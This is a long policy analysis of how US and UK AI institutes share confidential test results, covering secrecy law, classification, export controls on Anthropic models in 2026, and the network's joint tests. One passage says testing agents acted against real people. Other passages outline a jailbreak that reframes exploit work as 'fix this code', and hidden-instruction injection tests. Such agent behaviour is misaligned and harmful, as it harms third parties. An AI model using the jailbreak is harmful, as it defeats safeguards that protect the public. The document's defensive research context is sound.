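American law may work in a similar way. A non-binding promise of secrecy can be the kind of assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court described in 2019. In that case, grocers had relied on the government's long-standing promises to shops in the food stamp programme. By inference, a memorandum with a developer could help an agency withhold the developer's information even if the developer could not enforce the memorandum.

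A memorandum that only mentions "sharing information" does not settle whether a recipient may show a score to a British minister, or to the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator. A short covering note with each transfer could settle this by naming who may see the material and for what purpose.

### Classified tests and results

Classification gives the government more control over who sees a test result. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, American officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could damage national security. Eligible subjects include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters related to national security. Officials may not classify information merely to prevent embarrassment to an organisation.

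Officials could plausibly classify a score from a government test of a model's hacking ability. A developer's own description of its filter would be harder to classify, because the company wrote it and keeps a copy. Officials could more easily classify their own analysis of the filter's weaknesses, but they would then have to consider how the developer could fix those weaknesses if its engineers had no clearance to read about them.

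The order of June 2026 makes this a practical problem because its benchmarks are classified. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the framework, and officials can share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. If an assessment is classified, the US institute probably cannot send it to London on its own authority, even if the developer consents. It would also need permission from the agency that produced the assessment or from someone with authority over that agency.

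Once that permission exists, classification makes transfers between the governments more orderly. The United States and Britain have had a general security agreement since 1961. Such agreements usually require the recipient to give the material similar protection, use it only for the agreed purpose, ask before passing it to a third country, and respect private rights such as trade secrets. Marking material "Secret" therefore does not cancel the developer's rights, and an institute that needed the developer's permission before classification would presumably still need it afterwards.

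Exemption 1 of the American Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold properly classified information from public requests. The British Act does not exempt information merely because it is classified, so the Cabinet Office would still have to rely on national security, foreign relations or another listed ground. An American classification would be strong evidence that the United States expected secrecy.

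Classification can also protect information that Britain shares in confidence where other American law does not. The 2009 order lets US officials classify information that a foreign government provided in confidence, and presumes that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. However, fewer people at the US institute could then use the information. A jailbreak method that only cleared staff can read, on separate computers, is much less useful to a team testing an ordinary commercial model.

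### One transfer under both systems

Suppose an official at the US institute wants to email two things to a colleague at the UK institute. One is a developer's description of which questions about viruses a filter blocks. The other is a score showing that the developer's unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, solved 60% of the institute's hacking tasks. Neither is classified, and the agreement with the developer is an ordinary memorandum that does not mention allies.

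The developer supplied the description in confidence, and it concerns how the product works, so the Trade Secrets Act very probably forbids the official to send it. If the developer agrees in writing that the UK institute may have that document, the official can very probably send it. An agreement to "government testing" might not be enough, because it does not clearly cover a foreign government.

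If the agreement were a CRADA, the flat ban on disclosing a partner's information would also apply. The statute has no express exception for consent. The ban exists to protect the partner, so the partner can presumably waive it for a named recipient, but the official's lawyers would want the waiver to mention the statute.

The score's legal status is less certain. It may fall outside Exemption 4 because the institute produced it. But the Trade Secrets Act covers any information officials come across in their work that "concerns or relates to" a company's processes or operations, even if the company didn't supply it. It is arguable whether a hacking score does, since it reveals what an unreleased product can do but not how the developer built it. A cautious official would ask for consent to send the score too, especially as the memorandum may restrict the use of results.

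Under a CRADA, the director could choose how to protect the score, and the statute would not require the developer's consent to share it with an ally, though the terms of the agreement might. If the hacking tasks belonged to the National Security Agency or a contractor, the developer could not consent on the owner's behalf to releasing details that revealed the tasks. Consent would also have no effect on export controls.

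Once both items reach London, the British colleague must keep them secret. The colleague owes the developer a duty of confidence over the description. If the US institute marked the email as confidential, section 3 of the Official Secrets Act could make a damaging leak of either item a crime. Neither protection depends on a contract between the developer and the UK institute. The developer's consent to the transfer does not weaken them either, because agreeing to show something to one institute does not permit its publication.

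If a journalist asked the Cabinet Office for both the description and the score, it could refuse the description under sections 27, 41 and 43. Most of those grounds would no longer apply if the developer later published the description. The main ground for refusing the score would be section 27, because the score came from the United States in confidence. That ground would still apply if the developer agreed to publication, since the confidence also belongs to the American government. The Cabinet Office would still have to weigh the public interest, and the journalist would have a reasonable argument for release if the score showed a serious danger unknown to the public.

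The journalist could also send the same request to NIST. Exemption 4 should protect the description there. The score might have to be released, because the institute produced it and it is not classified, unless NIST could rely on another exemption or on the special protection for CRADA results. NIST must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so it could black out the developer's technical details and leave the 60% score. An American newspaper could then publish the score even though the British had refused to release it.

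The developer could send the description directly to London, so that the American official would need to clear only the score.

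## How the US government can block or delay an ally's access

The American government can block or delay British testers' access to a model even when the developer wants to share it. The Commerce Department can require an export licence, which makes it illegal to share the model without one. It used this power in June 2026. The White House can also ask the developer to wait, and had reportedly done so by September.

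### Deemed exports

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the law.

Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even if this happens inside the United States. An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee.

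US export controls still apply after the information arrives. If the UK institute passed a controlled American document to Canada, that would be a re-export. Showing it to an Indian researcher on the institute's own London staff could be a "deemed re-export" to India. An institute that hires internationally may therefore need to check its testers' nationalities as well as their security clearances.

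Export licensing can block or delay an ally's access only if the information is controlled for that country. Much ordinary commercial technology can go to Britain without a licence, probably including a description of a chatbot's filter. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the controlled list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

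The regulations do not cover published technology, meaning information or software that is already available to the public without limits on passing it on. This exception applies to open-weight models, public tests such as Cybench, and open-source testing software. It is little help in sharing developer information, which is non-public by definition. Selling access to a model does not seem to count as publishing it, since in June 2026 Commerce restricted a model that was already on general sale.

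Another exception, License Exception GOV, lets exporters send many controlled items to the agencies of "cooperating governments" without a licence. Britain is a cooperating government and the UK institute is part of its Cabinet Office, so a transfer to the institute could qualify. However, the exception leaves out many sensitive items, and other rules can override it. The rule on military-intelligence users, which Commerce invoked in June, limits the exception to the American government's own staff and agencies, so an ally could lose it when a model causes the most concern.

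Testers often just send prompts to a model on the developer's computers and get answers, so they receive no technology in the usual sense. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that view, a British tester could use a very dangerous model without a licence, as long as the developer did not share its weights or design documents. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, when the Commerce Department acted as if such use were an export.

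### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, "including deemed export". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users'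 nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", by which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a separate regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters saw the letter and reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the stated reason was fear of access by such users.

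The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

Mayer Brown doubted that the law allowed this. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not have it. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about a few hostile countries to require licences for the whole world. But it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern.

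One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such arguments matter more than usual because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of agencies. Lifting the controls has probably made a ruling on those arguments less likely.

### What set it off

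Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to assess their paper, described the method in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, by hand and in several steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

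Anthropic also played down the finding, reporting that weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

These accounts come from the company and an expert it had consulted, and the government has not published its own analysis. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When asked who did such evaluations, he pointed to the US institute. But Anthropic reported on 30 June that the US institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied, although they may have done so only after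 it was issued.

The White House blamed Anthropic for the export controls. An unnamed senior official told Politico that they were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

### What allies lost

British companies, hospitals and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption. An anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and Washington did not announce one before lifting the controls for everyone.

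The UK institute was in a better position than most users because it had finished its pre-release tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists it among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords that the British government had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators about the risks. If the order had come a month earlier, Britain would have had much less to base that advice on.

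The order's quoted wording made no exception for allied governments, so it covered any further British testing. It is not public whether the British institute's testers had separate access that Anthropic also cut off. When Anthropic later described the tests of its improved safeguards, it credited the US institute but did not mention the British one. The omission may mean the order excluded British testers from the second round, or only that Anthropic was trying to satisfy the US government.

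The same wording could complicate joint testing. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign staff could trigger a deemed export by using a controlled model indirectly, through internal software or automated agents. If the two institutes shared a testing platform, they would have had to block British staff from any part that called Fable 5.

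### How it ended

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes his withdrawal letter.

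In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but this also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

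Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations at first, even though it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners, so in practice the government still had a say in who got the model.

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and safeguards, staff to help its testers, and computing power for their research. It made no equivalent promise to any allied government in that announcement.

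### The objections

Security experts wrote an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. It had 42 signatures when iTnews covered it and nearly 80 in IAPP's account, with signatories from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) names Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as the group's leader. The signatories argued that defenders had lost their best tool while attackers could use other models with similar abilities, some of them Chinese and free to download. Some signatories accepted regulation in principle, but all wanted a transparent process based on scientific evaluation.

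This argument works well for Fable 5, whose safeguards were supposed to hold back the most dangerous abilities, but less well for Mythos 5. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, so the existence of weaker rivals gives little reason to let it spread.

Allied governments objected mainly to how easily Washington could cut them off. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington had made no commitment by 22 June, according to Chandler's *Anthropic Fable 5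 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (2026).

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the volatility of the American approach more than its strictness. That criticism is fair from an ally's point of view, because a British institute can plan around a fixed waiting period but not around an order that arrives on a Friday evening and ends 18 days later.

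### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

The next dispute had no published order, so it is harder to establish what happened. The table lists the steps in order, with the evidence for each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| Later in September | The UK institute's director tells a Commons committee that it lacks access | His published letter |
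| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed officials |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg | An unnamed official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | A newspaper report |
| 12 October | The AI minister says that tests of the latest models are under way | A minister, on the record |

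In his letter, the director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had explained that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In April, by contrast, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced that model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

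The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, although an unnamed senior official had defended the policy to Politico.

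The White House's reported reversal is less certain than its request. Reuters repeated the Telegraph's report, but Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Straits Times. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so British access to a Google model does not confirm that the White House had dropped it. The Indian Express reported that conversations the government had had made Narayan "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. This suggests that ministers had negotiated and expected some access to come later.

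Better evidence came in December, when the UK institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's safeguards were disabled, so OpenAI must have given the institute or its partners special access. The results do not show whether British testers had the model before its release, or whether Anthropic has since given them Mythos 5.1.

### Did the request cause the withholding?

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of it. If the White House made the request after 1 September, it could have prolonged the British institute's exclusion but not caused it.

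There is better evidence that the government had some part in the decision. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. It had written almost the same about Mythos 5 on 30 June, nearly three months before Politico's story. The restriction on Mythos 5.1 may therefore have continued an arrangement from the summer, when the company had promised to cooperate on future models and knew that Commerce could reimpose controls.

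Anthropic might also have had its own reasons for withholding the model. The UK institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people, which would make any developer cautious. But Anthropic did not give this as its reason, and it would not explain why no one else outside the United States got the model either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. That account places more of the responsibility on the companies than the later reporting does.

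Most likely, Anthropic would not give a Mythos model to foreigners without the US government's agreement, which it did not yet have. It has not been proven that this particular request was the reason.

### "Every new frontier model"

The senior official told Politico that having the US review a model first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". OpenAI had let the UK institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. If that policy required allies to wait until a model's launch, Astra was an exception, and the official was wrong to say the policy covered every model.

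The official may have meant only that American testers go first. In that case, the US government could have finished testing Astra, and the British could then have tested it before launch. The dates of the two governments' tests are not public, so the Astra case alone cannot rule out this interpretation.

Fable 5 fits the policy less well. Anthropic said the American government and the UK institute attacked the model's safeguards during the same weeks before launch, which sounds more like simultaneous testing than taking turns. The policy may have begun after that testing, since the executive order setting up the American review window dates from 2 June, a week before the model came out. But then "every new frontier model" would cover only a few months of releases, and Astra would be one of the main examples.

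It is also odd that the White House had to ask for this in September if it was already policy. It may have been reminding the companies of an existing rule, or the official may have been describing a new preference as an old practice. The evidence slightly favours the second explanation.

### How a request differs from an order

| | June order | Reported September request |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A signed letter to Anthropic | Unpublished |
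| Legal power cited | Export control law | None reported |
| Who could not have the models | Any foreign person without a licence | The UK institute, until US review |
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Consequence of refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty |
| How it ended | A signed letter withdrawing it | A reported reversal |

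A developer that receives a legal order knows what it must not do. It can apply for a licence, or go to court if it thinks the government has exceeded its powers. A developer that receives only a request can legally refuse, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have sent a new model to London the next day if no other rule forbade it. But a developer that received a request would have no licence to apply for and probably nothing to ask a court to overturn.

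The June executive order describes a voluntary process, but in practice it is hard for developers to refuse a government that has recently switched off a company's main product. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. Axios reported that critics called the June controls a licensing system by another name, and Kessler's answer supports that view.

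A government request had already worked with OpenAI. In June, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, complained publicly that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

For an ally, a request is in some ways worse than an order, because the ally may not know there is anything to object to. The British government could at least read reports of the June letter and ask for an exemption. With a request, the developer can decline to comment, and the White House can drop the policy without ever acknowledging it. But a request is easier to reverse, because no official has to withdraw a legal finding about national security.

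### The American case for going first

The official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wants to secure American systems before partners receive the models. The second reason is stronger, because whoever tests a model first can start fixing their systems first. Theft of a model could also be very harmful. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

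But this justifies only a head start, perhaps a short one. American and British systems run much of the same software, so Americans often need to repair the same flaws that British testers find. Bloomberg describes the UK institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If Washington keeps its testers out, it loses their findings during the weeks when early warning is most useful.

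The fear in June that foreign military intelligence would use the models is a weak reason to exclude an allied institute, though it does justify asking how the institute protects its access. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June shows that Commerce could let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 while keeping it from others. Commerce could have added the UK institute to the exempt organisations.

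### Dependence on American permission

British politicians had raised the problem before September. In June, Lord Tarassenko warned the House of Lords that America would restrict access to its models again. He proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions". In July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, feared that partners could cut off access "at whim".

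Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Mythos 5.1 also raised the worry that Washington alone would review the most advanced models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the episode "just the start". He thought that any British AI strategy relying on the UK institute for more than another two years was "unserious". He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and will share less of it. The reported reversal in October counts against his timetable but does not remove the motive he described.

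The UK government's answer is to gain leverage by making things that other countries need. A minister told the Lords in June that it was investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in AI hardware. She did not commit to funding Lord Tarassenko's model.

A British model, if it were good enough, would help hospitals and companies that lose access to an American one, but it would not help the UK institute find out what the next American model can do. Britain needs the developer's permission to find that out and, since June, at least the US government's tolerance. Leverage in hardware might secure that tolerance, but chips take years to develop and new models appear every few months.

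A paper announced by the University of Surrey recommends negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would address the institute's problem more directly, since a company cannot promise to ignore its own government. The guarantee would need to cover export licences and informal requests, and to name the institute's staff regardless of nationality. It would also need to hold during unrelated disputes, since Washington suspended its last technology agreement with Britain within three months over trade.

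## What passes through the international network of institutes

The Network links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union, and its members mostly exchange testing methods. The published accounts of their first three joint tests mention no unreleased model and no confidential information from a developer. A member that wants to know about a model before its launch still has to ask the developer, or make an arrangement with another government.

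### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began as an idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They set out an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners" and listed steps they might take together, such as creating evaluations, monitoring safety incidents, and sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate".

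The United States launched the Network in San Francisco that November and became its first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul statement but did not join at the launch. Kenya joined although it was not a party to the statement.

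At the San Francisco meeting, the members adopted a mission statement and a research agenda on AI-generated fakes, for which governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million. They also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. That standard is hard to meet in confidential testing, because an outsider can't reproduce a test on a model that only one institute has.

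On the day it launched the Network, the United States also announced the TRAINS Taskforce, a separate body for its most sensitive tests. The taskforce consists only of national security experts from American agencies.

### The new name and the meetings of 2026

The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. The Australian Government lists representatives of every member except Kenya. In San Diego that December, the members gave the Network its present name, which no longer includes "AI Safety Institutes". Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same.

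The new name describes the Network's work better than the old one, since its joint tests had been mainly about how to measure models. Britain's job as coordinator is modest. It promised to help shape rigorous approaches to measurement and to lead the writing of more detailed guidance in 2026. No published document gives the coordinator, or the chair before it, any power to obtain another member's results.

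The United States remained active and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) states that the United States wanted technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for American interests. A government can pursue those aims by influencing common standards, without sharing confidential test results.

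That month, the members published a consensus that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. But the members and the companies they consulted had not settled what information evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a tension between openness about methods and "limiting the replication of concerning capabilities".

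The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models). In a separate post, the Canadian institute took up the question left open in San Diego. It proposed that evaluators be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and test questions on weapons or hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is sensible advice on what to publish, but it does not settle what one institute may send another in confidence, when the recipient might need those jailbreak details.

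### What "as appropriate" commits members to

The network's mission statement, published in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, covers sharing results under both research and testing. Under research, members plan to share "the most relevant results, as appropriate". Under testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, work that "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

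The phrase "domestic evaluations" is broad enough to include a pre-deployment test that the US or UK institute runs under an agreement with a developer, so the members evidently thought that such results might sometimes reach other members.

The Network's mission statement does not oblige members to share results. Members only "plan" to do the work it describes, that work only "may" include sharing, and neither clause defines when sharing is appropriate or who decides. In practice, the institute that holds the result decides. The US institute could never send the Network a result, and never give a reason, without breaching the mission statement.

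The two clauses don't create a confidential channel either. A channel would need rules on who may read a document, how to store it, whether the recipient may pass it on, and what happens after a leak. Neither clause contains such rules, and no published account of the Network's work describes any. Some members may have agreed on them privately.

The vague wording, "as appropriate", is defensible because it let all ten members sign. An institute often holds a developer's information on condition that it keeps it secret, so it could not honestly have promised to share that information with the other nine. But the wording also means that a member with no frontier developer at home, such as Kenya, cannot cite the statement when it asks for a result.

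### The pilot test of Llama 3.1

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They acknowledged that two of these were probably too easy for current models, but their aim was to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about Llama.

The Singaporean, British and American institutes all gave the model GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the British got 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%, a gap that would normally suggest someone had tested a different model. NIST's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's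 text in different ways and gave the model different amounts of room to reason. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

An institute that had received only Singapore's first score could not have found this error. The same applies whenever one institute passes another only a headline number.

The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage does not answer. A model that makes up an answer loses marks. Here the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

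| Institute | Examples shown to the model | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

F1 combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that it contains. All of these scores are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Anyone who receives such a score from an ally needs to know which of the two the tester was trying to measure.

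Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples in English for every question, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members discussed this, concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and designed the next exercise around that idea.

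### Ten languages and a French benchmark

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, whose first results came out in February 2025. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report, and it covers jailbreaks and requests involving privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

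Singapore ran the models and had another model grade the answers. Each institute then asked speakers of its languages to grade the answers too. Protections outside English were usually a little weaker, within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. Protections against jailbreaks were the weakest.

Human graders were essential for catching errors in the automatic grades, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Before the human check, the automatic grades had looked similar across most languages. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. An automatic grader that gave the warning too much weight could mistake such an answer for a refusal.

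Vij and colleagues name both models but do not say which one received which scores, so the members withheld some information even about public models. The omission does little harm because the test questions are public and anyone can run them again.

The exercise also included hacking tests, which are more relevant to confidential sharing. The UK institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on an internal benchmark that France had developed. It made ten attempts at each task, or 130,000 runs on the French benchmark alone. Japan and South Korea translated the hacking tests, and the United States and Singapore helped with the analysis, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

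The French benchmark is the most sensitive item known to have been used in any of the three exercises. France could share it without asking any company because the benchmark was its own. The exercise shows that members will trust each other with private test material, at least for a test on a public model, but it doesn't show whether they would do so with a developer's secrets.

### The agent tests, without the United States

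The Network presented its third exercise, on AI agents, in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant and doesn't explain the absence. The commerce secretary had reorganised the US institute in June 2025, which may have contributed. The institute did help indirectly, since the hacking tests used its public version of Cybench.

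Singapore led the tests on fraud and on leaks of personal information. Each of two models attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, using simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Some requests were vague, such as one to email a person whose name matched two contacts. A safe agent would ask which one the user meant.

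On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. Automatic graders were not much help in settling these differences, since one disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%.

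Canada's contribution on Farsi shows how easily a tester can misread a safety score. Both models seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian institute found that they often failed to operate the translated tools. It suspected that the models were just worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An ally who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi.

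The UK institute led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The three changed one setting at a time on two open-weight models to see what affected the results. Most changes made little difference. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

Faults in the tests were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". A government that relied on scores from faulty tests could underestimate a model's abilities.

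The report also contradicts itself about which model got worse when the testers made its output more random. In the main analysis, "Model E" got worse and "Model F" hardly changed, but the summary of key findings reverses them. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to see which version is right. The main analysis is probably correct, since a separate chapter on the same setting is consistent with it.

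In this exercise, Singapore sent out results and grading guides, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the hacking results. Two of the models, one used as an agent and one as a grader, were closed-weight, so members could not have downloaded them. South Korea was still able to run the closed agent at eleven settings, five times each. Seah and colleagues mention no agreement with its developer, so South Korea most likely used ordinary paid access. There is no sign that this exercise, or either of the earlier ones, involved an unreleased model.

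### What public models can and cannot teach

Testing public models together shows the network's members how their software, prompts and grading differ, which helps them interpret each other's results on any model, including a confidential one. The exercises also gave smaller institutes practice and drew on language skills that no single institute has. Public models can themselves be dangerous enough to matter, as the American and British assessment of Kimi K3 showed.

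But institutes can't learn some of what they most need to know from a public model. The Network's tests could measure whether Gemma 2 refused a request, but not how well a company's private filters catch harmful requests or how quickly the company notices an attacker and closes the account. The tests also couldn't give any warning before a launch, since these models had already been released.

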